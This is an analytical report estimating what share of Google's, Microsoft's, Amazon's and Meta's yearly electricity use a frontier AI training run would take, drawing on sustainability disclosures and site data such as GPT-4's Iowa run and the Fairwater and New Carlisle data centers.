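Growth in electricity use also understates growth in computing because chips become more efficient. Google reported in 2025 that its data centers delivered over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier. That is about 43 percent more each year, close to the 40 percent that EPRI uses for AI chips generally. Since Google's electricity use grew about 2.6-fold between 2019 and 2024, its computing grew roughly fifteenfold.

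### How large a Gemini run could be

Without an energy figure from Google, we have to estimate the size of a Gemini run from indirect evidence. We can start from the forum commenter's guess that Gemini 3 Pro was the right size for a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The computing equipment in such a cluster would draw about 102 MW on average. Google's PUE of 1.09 raises that to 111 MW, or 0.27 TWh over 100 days. This estimate assumes that TPUs are as energy-efficient as H100s, so it may be too high if Google used its newer chips.

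The estimate is higher for a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 800 million H100-hours. At 1.11 kW per chip, including overhead, that run would use 0.88 TWh.

The capacity of the developer sets another limit, since a run cannot use more chips than the developer has. For Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, OpenAI's average of about 1.13 GW in 2025 can serve as a yardstick. If Google DeepMind had the same capacity, with 70 percent utilization and Google's PUE, the calculation would be:

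1.13 GW × 0.7 × 1.09 = 0.86 GW

Over 90 days, that is 1.86 TWh for all of the developer's work. If half of the capacity went to research and development, as at OpenAI, a training run that used all of that half would consume 0.93 TWh.

| Assumption about the run | Run energy | Share of Google's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to 100,000 H100s for 100 days | 0.27 TWh | 0.6% |
| All research capacity of a developer like OpenAI for 90 days | 0.93 TWh | 2.1% |
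| 10²⁷ operations at H100 efficiency | 0.88 TWh | 2.0% |
| All capacity of a developer like OpenAI for 90 days | 1.86 TWh | 4.3% |

The last row is deliberately extreme because it leaves no chips for users or experiments. The two rows based on OpenAI scale with capacity, so if Google DeepMind had twice OpenAI's capacity, the last row would rise to 3.7 TWh, or 8.5 percent of Google's total. Google DeepMind could quite possibly have more capacity than OpenAI because Google has its own chip supply.

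Google's electricity data provide a separate check. Its data centers used 21.6 TWh more in 2025 than in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. That increase averages about 2.5 GW over the year. If all of it went to AI and none to growth in ordinary services, a 1 GW run would have taken 40 percent of the added power for as long as it lasted. The other 60 percent would have had to cover AI in Search and Gemini, every cloud customer and all other research.

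The true figure could exceed this ceiling, because Google already used AI heavily before 2022 and may have replaced older servers with AI chips without raising its total electricity use. Still, a Gemini training run that drew a gigawatt in 2025 looks unlikely. An estimate of 0.3 to 1 TWh for a single run fits the evidence better, and would be roughly 0.6 to 2 percent of Google's electricity that year.

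## Microsoft: totals by location and a large leased share

Microsoft used 37.03 TWh of electricity in its fiscal year 2025, about 15 percent less than Google used in calendar 2025. More than half of Microsoft's electricity went to buildings, mostly leased, that are not on its list of owned data centers. GPT-4, the best-known frontier model trained at its sites, belongs to OpenAI.

### Electricity from fiscal 2020 to 2025

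Microsoft's fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 through June 2025, so it overlaps by only six months with the year covered by Google's 2025 figure. The totals below come from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Total | Average fleet power |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.77 TWh | 1.2 GW |
| 2021 | 13.62 TWh | 1.6 GW |
| 2022 | 18.15 TWh | 2.1 GW |
| 2023 | 23.57 TWh | 2.7 GW |
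| 2024 | 29.83 TWh | 3.4 GW |
| 2025 | 37.03 TWh | 4.2 GW |

Microsoft's total electricity use more than tripled in five years, growing 24 to 33 percent each year. The next table compares the standard runs with the fiscal 2025 total and two parts of it: the 20.90 TWh used in North America and the 15.93 TWh used by the data centers that Microsoft owns and lists by location.

| Standard run | Company total | North America | Listed owned data centers |
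|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 GW for 90 days | 5.8% | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| 1 GW for a year | 23.7% | 41.9% | 55.0% |

North America accounts for 56 percent of Microsoft's electricity use and 74 percent of Google's. Knowing that a training run took place there therefore rules out a larger share of Microsoft's electricity use (44 percent) than of Google's (26 percent).

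Microsoft published these figures in July 2026, more than a year after the fiscal year ended. On the same schedule, the electricity for a run that began in July 2026 would first appear in a total published in mid-2028.

### Electricity by location

In Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026), the company presents electricity use by metropolitan area as a new disclosure. The list covers 29 locations, each of which can contain several data centers. These are the eight largest:

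| Location | Electricity, fiscal 2025 | Average power | Share a 100 MW, 90-day run would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boydton, Virginia | 3.11 TWh | 355 MW | 7% |
| Des Moines, Iowa | 2.15 TWh | 246 MW | 10% |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1.44 TWh | 164 MW | 15% |
| Quincy, Washington | 1.38 TWh | 158 MW | 16% |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1.31 TWh | 149 MW | 17% |
| Hollands Kroon, Netherlands | 1.29 TWh | 147 MW | 17% |
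| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 1.09 TWh | 125 MW | 20% |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 0.95 TWh | 109 MW | 23% |

A gigawatt run lasting 90 days would use 2.16 TWh, about as much as Microsoft's owned data centers in the Des Moines area used in all of fiscal 2025. Only Boydton used more, and such a run there would have left 0.95 TWh for everything else, an average of 109 MW over the year. That seems too little for Microsoft's largest location, so it is very unlikely that any listed location hosted a gigawatt run that year.

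The same reasoning rules out 16 of the 29 locations for a smaller run of 100 MW over 90 days. Such a run uses 0.216 TWh, and each of these locations used less than that in the year, so none can have hosted the complete run. The company total doesn't allow this kind of conclusion because it is far larger than the electricity use of any single run.

Three of the other 13 locations are not much larger. A run of that size would have taken 58 percent of the year's electricity in Chicago, 64 percent in Singapore and 72 percent in East Wenatchee, Washington. In the remaining ten, it would have taken less than a third and could have gone unnoticed. There is also only one year of location data, so an outsider can't compare a location's total with an earlier one.

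### What the list leaves out

Microsoft lists only data centers it owns and operates. It leaves out leased sites, the electricity used in commissioning (testing new buildings and equipment before they enter service), and locations that together account for less than 1 percent of the electricity and water used by its owned data centers. The last group used at most about 0.16 TWh, less than the smallest standard run. The amount used in commissioning is unknown, but it may be significant at a new AI site, where testing can involve large loads.

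The 29 locations together use 43 percent of Microsoft's electricity. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) reports the same share and adds that Microsoft increasingly leases capacity from wholesale providers, which build data centers and rent them to other companies.

The remaining 21.1 TWh also includes offices and laboratories. Google used about 1.2 TWh outside its data centers in 2025. If Microsoft's offices and laboratories used a similar amount, its leased data centers used close to 20 TWh, or more than half of the company's electricity.

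Microsoft does not say where its leased data centers are or how much electricity each uses. But it publishes electricity totals by region, and subtracting the listed locations' use from those totals shows roughly where the rest is used. The table counts the one Mexican location as part of Latin America.

| Region | Total | Listed owned data centers | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.90 TWh | 11.68 TWh (56%) | 9.2 TWh |
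| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 9.98 TWh | 3.54 TWh (36%) | 6.4 TWh |
| Asia | 5.49 TWh | 0.70 TWh (13%) | 4.8 TWh |
| Latin America | 0.66 TWh | 0.01 TWh (1%) | 0.7 TWh |

The North American remainder, 9.2 TWh with no specific location given, is about as large as the combined use of Microsoft's five largest US locations. A 90-day run at one gigawatt would use 23 percent of that amount. An outsider who had ruled out such a run at every listed location would still have to consider the remainder.

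### The operational-control rule and leased buildings

Microsoft, like Alphabet, counts the facilities it has operational control over. Its rule explicitly includes leased data centers, so the company total should include the electricity used by a training run in a leased building, even though the list of locations does not.

Alphabet's electricity total appears to leave out the overhead in leased buildings, while Microsoft's seems to include it. Alphabet reports this overhead in a separate emissions category for leased assets. Microsoft says that category is "not relevant" because it already includes leased assets in its direct emissions and its emissions from purchased energy. A 100 MW run in a leased building would therefore probably add the full 100 MW to Microsoft's average draw while it lasted. The rule is less clear for a building that Microsoft shares with other tenants, where the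 cooling has to be divided among them.

Microsoft's total includes the electricity used by servers it rents to customers. Microsoft reports emissions from assets it leases to others, but it calculates them from the floor area of space it sublets, and they came to only 6,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in fiscal 2025, compared with 12 million tons for its purchased energy at average grid intensity. The electricity for OpenAI's work on Microsoft's servers must therefore be in Microsoft's own total.

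### Which OpenAI runs count

OpenAI also trains and runs models on other companies' computers. The largest such site is Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Epoch AI lists as owned by Oracle, a software and cloud company. At 70 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.4, a run that used the whole site for 90 days would consume about 1.7 TWh, none of which would appear in Microsoft's total.

CoreWeave rents out AI servers. If OpenAI rents them directly, their electricity is outside Microsoft's total. If Microsoft rents them and passes the capacity on to OpenAI, whether their electricity counts depends on who controls the equipment. CoreWeave would normally operate its own servers, so Microsoft would be buying a service, and the electricity would probably be outside its total as well. Microsoft's boundary rule does not mention this case.

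| Where OpenAI's run takes place | In Microsoft's total? | In its list of locations? |
|---|---|---|
| Data center that Microsoft owns | Yes | Yes |
| Data center that Microsoft leases | Yes | No |
| Servers that Microsoft rents from a firm such as CoreWeave | Probably not | No |
| Servers that OpenAI rents from Oracle or CoreWeave | No | No |

OpenAI's disclosed capacity gives a rough upper limit on its share of Microsoft's electricity use. If that capacity grew at a steady percentage rate between the year-end figures, it averaged about 0.64 GW during Microsoft's fiscal 2025. At 70 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.2, it would have used 4.7 TWh, or 13 percent of Microsoft's total. Any computing OpenAI did at other companies' sites would lower its true share. The figure covers all of OpenAI's computing, not one training run, and may leave out OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own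 customers.

A verifier would therefore need data from several companies to measure OpenAI's electricity use. Microsoft's total would become a worse guide as OpenAI moved work elsewhere, and could even fall short of expectations in a year when OpenAI trained its largest model.

### GPT-4 as a test case

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a good test case because outsiders know roughly where it was trained, when training ended and what hardware it used. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed in May 2023 that the company had built a supercomputing data center in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI to train the model (O'Brien and Fingerhut, 2023, *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft’s water consumption*). The data center was in or near West Des Moines, where Microsoft already had several others. OpenAI says it finished training the model in August 2022.

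The hardware figures are less official. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, so Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, drew on many sources to describe the model and its training. The most common account is that OpenAI used 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Tor Björn Minde of the Swedish research institute RISE attributes the chip count to OpenAI, but Farrow (2025), in *Musings on LLMs*, traces it to an article that used leaked data. The research firm SemiAnalysis, for which Patel and Wong wrote, has also estimated about 20,000 chips.

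SemiAnalysis estimates that the run took 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, which provides a partial check on the number of chips. To finish in 90 to 100 days, 20,000 chips would have to run at 40 to 44 percent of their theoretical speed, and 25,000 chips at 32 to 35 percent. EPRI gives 30 to 40 percent as the usual range for large runs, so the larger cluster fits slightly better, but the difference is too small to decide between them.

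Minde estimates that the run used 50 GWh, based on 25,000 chips in servers of eight, 6.5 kW per server and 100 days of training. The estimate leaves out cooling and network equipment, but it also assumes that every server draws its full rated power, which largely offsets the omission.

Epoch AI lists a training power of 19 MW, including cooling, slightly below EPRI's 22 MW. Over 90 to 100 days, 19 MW is 41 to 46 GWh. The table also applies two factors from the Grok 3 example to both chip counts, 14 percent for network and other equipment and 70 percent utilization. It uses a PUE of 1.17, which S&P Global gives as Microsoft's 2025 average.

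| Basis of the estimate | Power | Run energy |
|---|---|---|
| Minde, 25,000 chips for 100 days | 20 MW | about 50 GWh |
| Epoch AI's power figure, for 90 to 100 days | 19 MW | 41–46 GWh |
| 25,000 chips with all factors applied | 19 MW | 41–46 GWh |
| 20,000 chips with all factors applied | 15 MW | 33–36 GWh |

These estimates probably all rest on the same few leaks about the hardware, so they are not independent. Still, the run almost certainly used no more than about 50 GWh, unless the reported cluster size or duration is badly wrong. A reasonable central estimate is 45 GWh, about a fifth of the smallest standard run.

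Microsoft's fiscal 2022 ended on June 30, in the middle of the training period. If training took 90 to 100 days and ended in August, it began between late April and early June, and each fiscal year would include between a third and two-thirds of the electricity. If all 45 GWh had been used in one fiscal year, it would have been 0.25 percent of Microsoft's total for 2022 or 0.19 percent for 2023. If it were split evenly, it would have been about 0.1 percent of each year's total.

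So training the most capable model of its time used a negligible share of its host's yearly electricity. It drew just under 1 percent of the company's average fleet power while under way, and its share of each year's total was even smaller because the run was short and split between fiscal years.

Local data gave a stronger hint of GPT-4's effect on water use. O'Brien and Fingerhut found that Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons of water into its Iowa data centers in July 2022, the month before GPT-4's training ended, which was about 6 percent of the district's water use. But the figure covered the whole cluster of data centers, and Microsoft draws cooling water there only when the temperature exceeds 29.3°C, so a hot July would have raised it even without GPT-4.

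Company-wide water use is much weaker evidence. Microsoft originally reported that its water consumption rose 34 percent from 2021 to 2022, and Shaolei Ren, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, attributed most of the growth to AI. Microsoft has since recalculated those years and now puts the rise at 11 percent.

### The Fairwater sites

Microsoft's newest AI data centers, which it calls Fairwater, are on a different scale. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes them as built specifically to train and run AI models. The first two are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the Georgia site began operating in October 2025 and connects directly to the Wisconsin site.

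SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft gave no electricity figure for the Atlanta site, saying only that the wider network would use "multigigawatts". Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site's IT power was 321 MW at opening and rose to 636 MW in June 2026, when two more buildings began operating. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts that site at 369 MW since April 2026 and projects 737 MW in early 2027 and 2,263 MW in 2028.

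The table converts these capacities to average power, assuming 70 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.2, then shows how much electricity each site would use if a single run occupied the whole site for 90 days.

| Site | IT power | Average power | Energy in 90 days | Share of fiscal 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, from June 2026 | 636 MW | 534 MW | 1.15 TWh | 3.1% |
| Wisconsin, from April 2026 | 369 MW | 310 MW | 0.67 TWh | 1.8% |
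| Both together | 1,005 MW | 844 MW | 1.82 TWh | 4.9% |
| Wisconsin, projected for 2028 | 2,263 MW | 1,901 MW | 4.11 TWh | 11.1% |

At 83 percent utilization, the two sites together would average one gigawatt. To use both for one run, a developer would have to coordinate training over about 700 miles, much farther than the 15 to 50 miles EPRI reports for linked training sites, though Microsoft built the direct connection with such work in mind. The run would also need nearly all the capacity at both sites. SiliconANGLE names OpenAI as one of the Atlanta site's biggest customers, alongside the French AI company Mistral, xAI and Microsoft, so a single run probably gets only part of that site's capacity.

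The 2028 projection is the least certain. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reported in October that village planners had backed a revised plan for Fairwater Wisconsin, with fewer buildings and more than 5.8 million square feet of space. In November 2026, Epoch AI still ranked the site as the largest planned AI data center it tracks. Grid plans are no more reliable a measure of actual use. Epoch AI notes that the regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, more than three times the operating building's maximum draw, including overhead.

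Newer chips also need much less electricity for the same work. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that in December 2025, before its capacity doubled, the Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At 70 to 100 percent of its capacity at the time, the site would use roughly 9 to 12 GWh per run, compared with about 45 GWh for GPT-4's original training run.

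Neither site was operating before fiscal 2025 ended. Based on the opening dates and capacities above, the two sites would have added about 2.4 TWh to fiscal 2026, mostly in Georgia. At their mid-2026 capacity, they would use 7.4 TWh in a full year, a fifth of the fiscal 2025 total.

Only one of the two Fairwater sites is likely to appear in Microsoft's list of locations. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that Microsoft built the Wisconsin data center itself, so it should appear as an owned site. Epoch AI identifies the data center company QTS as the builder of the Georgia site and Microsoft as its tenant. The "Atlanta" entry in the current list, which averaged 1.3 MW in fiscal 2025, covers only data centers that Microsoft owns. If Microsoft keeps the same rule, that entry could stay tiny while a leased site nearby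 draws more than 500 MW. The company total would then include all the electricity used by a training run spread over both sites, but the list of locations would include only the Wisconsin part.

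## Amazon: a total that has to be inferred

Amazon does not publish its total electricity use, so outsiders have to estimate it from other figures. Its water use implies about 89 TWh for its data centers in 2025. Its carbon emissions imply about 62 to 67 TWh for the whole company, including warehouses and shops. The lower estimate is probably closer. A 90-day, one-gigawatt training run would use 2 to 4 percent of the total under either estimate.

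### What Amazon publishes instead

Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Report*, published in July 2026, gives a PUE of 1.14 for the company's data centers, lists its emissions and states that renewable energy matched 100 percent of its electricity use. It does not give the total amount of electricity used. The energy consumption entry in Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Reporting Framework Summary*, an index to standard disclosures, refers only to the same report.

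Amazon must know its total electricity consumption, because it uses that figure to calculate its renewable matching percentage. According to Ernst & Young, which reviewed the percentage, Amazon adds the output of its renewable energy projects to the renewable power already in local grids, then divides the sum by its total consumption. The review includes the percentage but neither the sum nor the total consumption.

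In its sustainability report, Amazon credits itself with 131,000 gigawatt-hours (131 TWh) of carbon-free energy production a year. This figure measures production, so it can't be used as the missing total for consumption. It also probably assumes that every project is finished. Amazon's projects have a combined capacity of 42 GW "once fully operational", and they would have to average 36 percent of that capacity all year to produce 131 TWh. Projects still under construction produce nothing, so actual output in 2025 was probably well below 131 TWh.

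Amazon's reported emissions from purchased electricity rose 34 percent in 2025, but this is a poor measure of growth in its electricity use. Amazon's clean energy contracts lower the figure, so it can rise when they cover a smaller share of the company's electricity. S&P Global (2026) takes the increase as a sign that Amazon is relying partly on conventional power plants as it expands.

### The estimate from water

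Amazon's data centers use water for cooling on hot days, and the company publishes both the amount and the rate per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Amazon puts its 2025 withdrawals at about 2.5 billion gallons, or 9.46 billion liters, and the rate at 0.12 liters per kWh. Dividing the amount by the rate gives the electricity:

9.46 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kWh = 79 billion kWh, or 79 TWh

Both inputs are rounded. The true amount could be from 2.45 to 2.55 billion gallons and the true rate from 0.115 to 0.125 liters, so the estimate could range from 74 to 84 TWh because of rounding alone. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Report AWS Summary*, which covers its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, gives the amount more precisely as 9.4 billion liters. That changes the estimate to 78 TWh and narrows the range to 75 to 82 TWh. Most of the remaining spread comes from the rate, which has only two significant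 digits.

The result covers only the electricity used by computing equipment, because Amazon defines the rate as liters withdrawn per kWh of "IT load", which leaves out cooling and other overhead. Multiplying by the PUE of 1.14 gives 89 TWh for the data centers' total electricity use, with a range of 85 to 94 TWh. Warehouses, offices and shops would add more.

The 9.4 billion liters and the rate are at least both based on withdrawals, meaning all the water a site takes in. Many companies report only the water that evaporates, but Quartz (2026) notes that Amazon's rate counts more than that.

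### The problem of shared buildings

The calculation also requires the 9.4 billion liters and the 0.12 rate to cover the same sites, and they probably don't. The 9.4 billion liters come from "leased, owned, and shared data centers", and the shared sites are colocation buildings. Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* likewise includes colocation in the company's water goal. But the 0.12 rate reportedly covers only data centers that Amazon owns or leases, and colocation reportedly supplied about a fifth of Amazon's computing power in 2024.

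Dividing all 9.4 billion liters by 0.12 liters per kWh overstates the electricity if colocation sites use more water per kWh than Amazon's own sites. Amazon compares its rate with an industry average of 0.84 liters per kWh, seven times as high. According to Latitude Media's *Amazon finally reports its annual water use at data centers*, that average comes from a study by a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who used International Energy Agency data and called for operators to disclose more so the estimate could be improved.

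The table shows how much the water rate at colocation sites matters, assuming that these sites account for a fifth of Amazon's computing electricity and that the PUE is 1.14 everywhere.

| Water rate at colocation sites | Computing electricity | With overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 liters per kWh, the same as Amazon's own sites | 78 TWh | 89 TWh |
| 0.30 liters per kWh | 60 TWh | 69 TWh |
| 0.50 liters per kWh | 48 TWh | 55 TWh |
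| 0.84 liters per kWh, the industry average | 36 TWh | 41 TWh |

The estimate in the last row is less than half the estimate in the first. Rounding has a much smaller effect. Amazon has not published a water rate for its colocation sites, so water data alone cannot show which row is right.

A separate water figure suggests that the first row is too high. Amazon says that efficiency measures saved 938 million liters in 2025 and let the rate fall from 0.15 to 0.12 liters per kWh. If the measures caused the entire drop, the savings correspond to 31 TWh of computing electricity, or 23 to 47 TWh allowing for rounding in the rates. The first row implies about 63 TWh at owned and leased sites. This is weak evidence because cooler weather could also have lowered the rate. If the measures caused only half of the drop, the same calculation would give 63 TWh.

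### A check from emissions

Amazon's emissions provide an independent estimate of its electricity use. Companies calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The market-based method credits clean energy contracts, while the location-based method multiplies the electricity used in each place by the local grid's average emissions, so the location-based figure tracks actual electricity use much more closely. Amazon's sustainability report omits the location-based figure from its main emissions table, but a footnote to Ernst & Young's review of the 2025 emissions gives it as 21.82 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent.

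Converting tons of emissions to electricity requires the average emissions per megawatt-hour, which Amazon does not publish. Google's and Microsoft's averages, about 0.35 and 0.32 tons per megawatt-hour on the same basis, can stand in for it.

| Assumed grid emissions | Amazon's total electricity |
|---|---|
| 0.35 tons per megawatt-hour, as at Google | 62 TWh |
| 0.32 tons per megawatt-hour, as at Microsoft | 67 TWh |
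| 0.28 tons per megawatt-hour | 78 TWh |
| 0.22 tons per megawatt-hour | 99 TWh |

These totals include everything under Amazon's operational control, from data centers to Whole Foods stores and chargers for delivery vans. They also include colocated computing, so this method avoids the main problem with the water estimate. They may still leave out some of the cooling in shared buildings, as Google's total does.

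If the first water estimate is right, Amazon's data centers used 89 TWh and the rest of the company used perhaps 5 to 10 TWh. Emissions from its electricity would then be only about 0.22 tons per megawatt-hour, a third less than Google's or Microsoft's. That seems unlikely, because Amazon has data centers in many of the same countries. The grid in Northern Virginia, its largest data center region, might be cleaner than average, which could lower the figure somewhat, but probably not by a third.

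The two methods agree if colocation sites use more water per kWh than Amazon's own data centers. Subtracting 5 to 10 TWh for other buildings from 62 to 67 TWh leaves 52 to 62 TWh for data centers. To match that, colocation sites would have to withdraw roughly 0.4 to 0.55 liters per kWh. That rate is three to five times Amazon's own but well below the industry average, so it is plausible.

The best single estimate of Amazon's total is therefore about 65 TWh, equal to an average fleet power of 7.4 GW. The total could reasonably be 60 to 80 TWh, and the uncorrected water figure of 79 TWh is near the top of that range. Even 60 TWh would be well above Google's 43.6 TWh or Microsoft's 37.0 TWh.

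### Growth and new capacity

Water data can also give a growth rate. At the sites it owns and operates, Amazon withdrew 2 percent less water in 2025 than in 2024, while the rate fell from 0.15 to 0.12 liters per kWh. Using less water per kWh but almost as much water overall means using more electricity:

0.98 × 0.15 ÷ 0.12 = 1.225

Computing electricity at those sites therefore grew about 22 percent, though because the two rates are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 14 to 32 percent. Amazon describes the change in the rate as a 20 percent improvement. If it calculated that from unrounded figures, the range narrows to about 21 to 24 percent. But the rounded rates also give exactly 20 percent, so Amazon may have used those, which would leave the range unchanged.

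The colocation problem affects this estimate less because the 2 percent fall excludes shared buildings. A smaller mismatch remains because the rate includes leased sites and the 2 percent fall may not. Leased and shared sites could also have grown faster or slower than other sites.

Location-based emissions support a similar growth rate. They were 15.67 million tons in 2023, according to Ernst & Young's review for that year, and rose 39 percent by 2025, or about 18 percent a year. Electricity use probably grew faster than emissions because grids have been getting cleaner. If emissions per megawatt-hour fell 3 to 5 percent a year, Amazon's electricity use grew 22 to 24 percent a year. For comparison, AWS's revenue grew 20 percent in 2025.

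If the whole company's electricity use grew 22 percent to 65 TWh, it rose by about 12 TWh from 2024. The range of 14 to 32 percent would mean an increase of 8 to 16 TWh. Warehouses and offices probably grew more slowly than data centers, which would lower these figures slightly.

Amazon's reported capacity additions are consistent with growth of this size. The company says it added more data center capacity in 2025 than any other company, including over 1.2 GW in the fourth quarter, but does not say whether this is IT power or total site power. At 70 percent utilization, with no further adjustment for overhead, 1.2 GW would use 7.4 TWh in a full year. If the new capacity came online evenly through the quarter, it used only about 0.9 TWh in 2025, so Amazon's electricity use would grow by about 6.4 TWh in 2026 even if it added nothing else.

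A verifier who took Amazon's falling water use as a sign of falling electricity use would have got the direction wrong. In Northern Virginia, the company cut water use by 42 percent in one year while demand for computing grew. It has designed its servers to tolerate more heat, so it now uses water to cool incoming air only when the outside temperature exceeds about 85°F.

### The share each run would take

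The table gives each standard run's share under the main estimates. The first column covers the whole company, the second shows the uncorrected simple water calculation, and the third adds data center overhead to that calculation.

| Standard run | Emissions estimate (62–67 TWh) | Water estimate (74–84 TWh) | Water estimate with overhead (85–94 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW for 90 days | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2–0.3% |
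| 1 GW for 90 days | 3.2–3.5% | 2.6–2.9% | 2.3–2.5% |
| 1 GW for a year | 13–14% | 10–12% | 9–10% |

The choice of estimate makes little difference to the run's share of Amazon's electricity. The 90-day gigawatt run uses 2.3 percent of the highest estimated total and 3.5 percent of the lowest, compared with 5.0 percent of Google's total and 5.8 percent of Microsoft's.

Estimates of Amazon's total range from 62 to 94 TWh. The 32 TWh gap is about 15 times the electricity used by the 90-day gigawatt run and nearly four times that used by the year-long one. An outsider can therefore estimate what share of Amazon's electricity a known run would take, but cannot detect an unknown run from the inferred total. Most of this uncertainty would disappear if Amazon published the total it already calculates.

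### The New Carlisle site

Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the clearest place to look for a very large run at the company. The table multiplies Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power, 1,037 MW, by Amazon's average PUE of 1.14 instead of the general hyperscaler figure of 1.2.

| Utilization | Site power | Energy in a year | Energy in 90 days | 90-day share of 65 TWh |
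|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.18 GW | 10.4 TWh | 2.6 TWh | 3.9% |
| 70% | 0.83 GW | 7.3 TWh | 1.8 TWh | 2.8% |

Using a rounder figure of 1.1 GW for the site's total power, a year at full load would take 9.6 TWh. By any of these estimates, that year would equal about 15 or 16 percent of Amazon's 2025 electricity. This comparison only shows scale, because the site's capacity in late 2026 is a poor guide to how much electricity it used in 2025.

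A run averaging 1 GW would need the whole site at about 85 percent utilization. The largest run in late 2026 is likely to use 0.5 to 1 TWh. If it lasted 100 days, it would take a quarter to a half of the site's average power at 70 percent utilization.

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published the power, duration or electricity use of a training run at the site. Amazon says Anthropic and OpenAI run their most demanding AI work on its infrastructure, but that could include inference as well as training. Amazon also says its Trainium3 chip does four times as much work per megawatt as the previous chip, so a run's electricity use would depend heavily on which generation it used.

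The electricity for a run at New Carlisle should count toward Amazon's total because Amazon operates the data center. But Anthropic also uses Google's chips and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, so an outsider with a confirmed date for a Claude training run still would not know which company's electricity to check.

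## Meta: the smallest fleet and the best-documented run

Meta used about 24.8 TWh of electricity in 2025, the least of the four hyperscalers and a little over half as much as Google. A training run of a given size therefore uses a larger share of Meta's electricity than of the other three companies'. Meta published detailed figures for one large run, Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 0.2 percent of the company's electricity in 2024.

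### Electricity from 2020 to 2025

The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025).

| Year | Total | Data centers only | Growth in total | Average fleet power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.17 TWh | 6.97 TWh | | 0.8 GW |
| 2021 | 9.42 TWh | 9.12 TWh | 31% | 1.1 GW |
| 2022 | 11.51 TWh | 11.17 TWh | 22% | 1.3 GW |
| 2023 | 15.33 TWh | 14.98 TWh | 33% | 1.7 GW |
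| 2024 | 18.42 TWh | 18.06 TWh | 20% | 2.1 GW |
| 2025 | 24.8 TWh | | 35% | 2.8 GW |

Meta released its next report on November 19, 2026. The 2025 total in the table comes from Faisal's article about that report, *Meta Rethinks Its 2030 Net-Zero Goal as AI Data Centers Push Emissions* (2026). Two other articles, Harder's *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (2026) and Clancy's *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (2026), give the same 35 percent growth rate but no total. Adding 35 percent to the 2024 figure gives 24.9 TWh, which is consistent with the table's 24.8 TWh. Clancy attributes the increase to new data centers.

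### How fleet size changes the share

The table compares the standard runs across the four companies, using the central estimate of 65 TWh for Amazon.

| Company and year | Total | 100 MW for 90 days | 1 GW for 90 days | 1 GW for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 18.42 TWh | 1.2% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| Meta, 2025 | 24.8 TWh | 0.9% | 8.7% | 35.3% |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 37.03 TWh | 0.6% | 5.8% | 23.7% |
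| Google, 2025 | 43.59 TWh | 0.5% | 5.0% | 20.1% |
| Amazon, 2025 | about 65 TWh | 0.3% | 3.3% | 13.5% |

If a company uses half as much electricity, the same run takes twice the share. On the 2025 figures, the same run takes a share at Meta that is 1.5 times as large as at Microsoft, 1.8 times as large as at Google and 2.6 times as large as at Amazon. A 570 MW run at Meta takes the same share as a 1 GW run of the same length at Google.

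Meta's total is probably smaller mainly because, unlike the other three, it has built data centers mostly for its own services.

A small fleet also makes a very large run less plausible. In 2024, a 1 GW run would have taken almost half of Meta's average fleet power while it lasted, with Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and all other work sharing the rest. In 2025 it would have taken 35 percent. Meta's average power rose by about 1.5 GW between 2022 and 2025, and a 1 GW run would have taken two-thirds of that increase, compared with 40 percent of Google's. The high percentages in the table are correct for a 1 GW run, but Meta almost certainly did not do one in either year.

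### What the total includes

Like Google and Microsoft, Meta counts the electricity used by facilities under its operational control. Its total includes leased data centers, which used 3.07 TWh in 2024, or 17 percent of the company's electricity. Since 2023, Meta has counted the cooling and other overhead in those buildings as part of its own purchased energy. If a run draws 100 MW at the meter of a leased building, Meta's total should therefore include all of that electricity.

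The index is not entirely consistent on this point, because its description of indirect emissions still mentions leased data center overhead. But emissions in that category were only about 25,000 tons in 2024, before Meta applied its clean energy contracts. At the average carbon intensity of the grids Meta uses, that corresponds to less than 0.1 TWh of electricity, which means little overhead can be missing.

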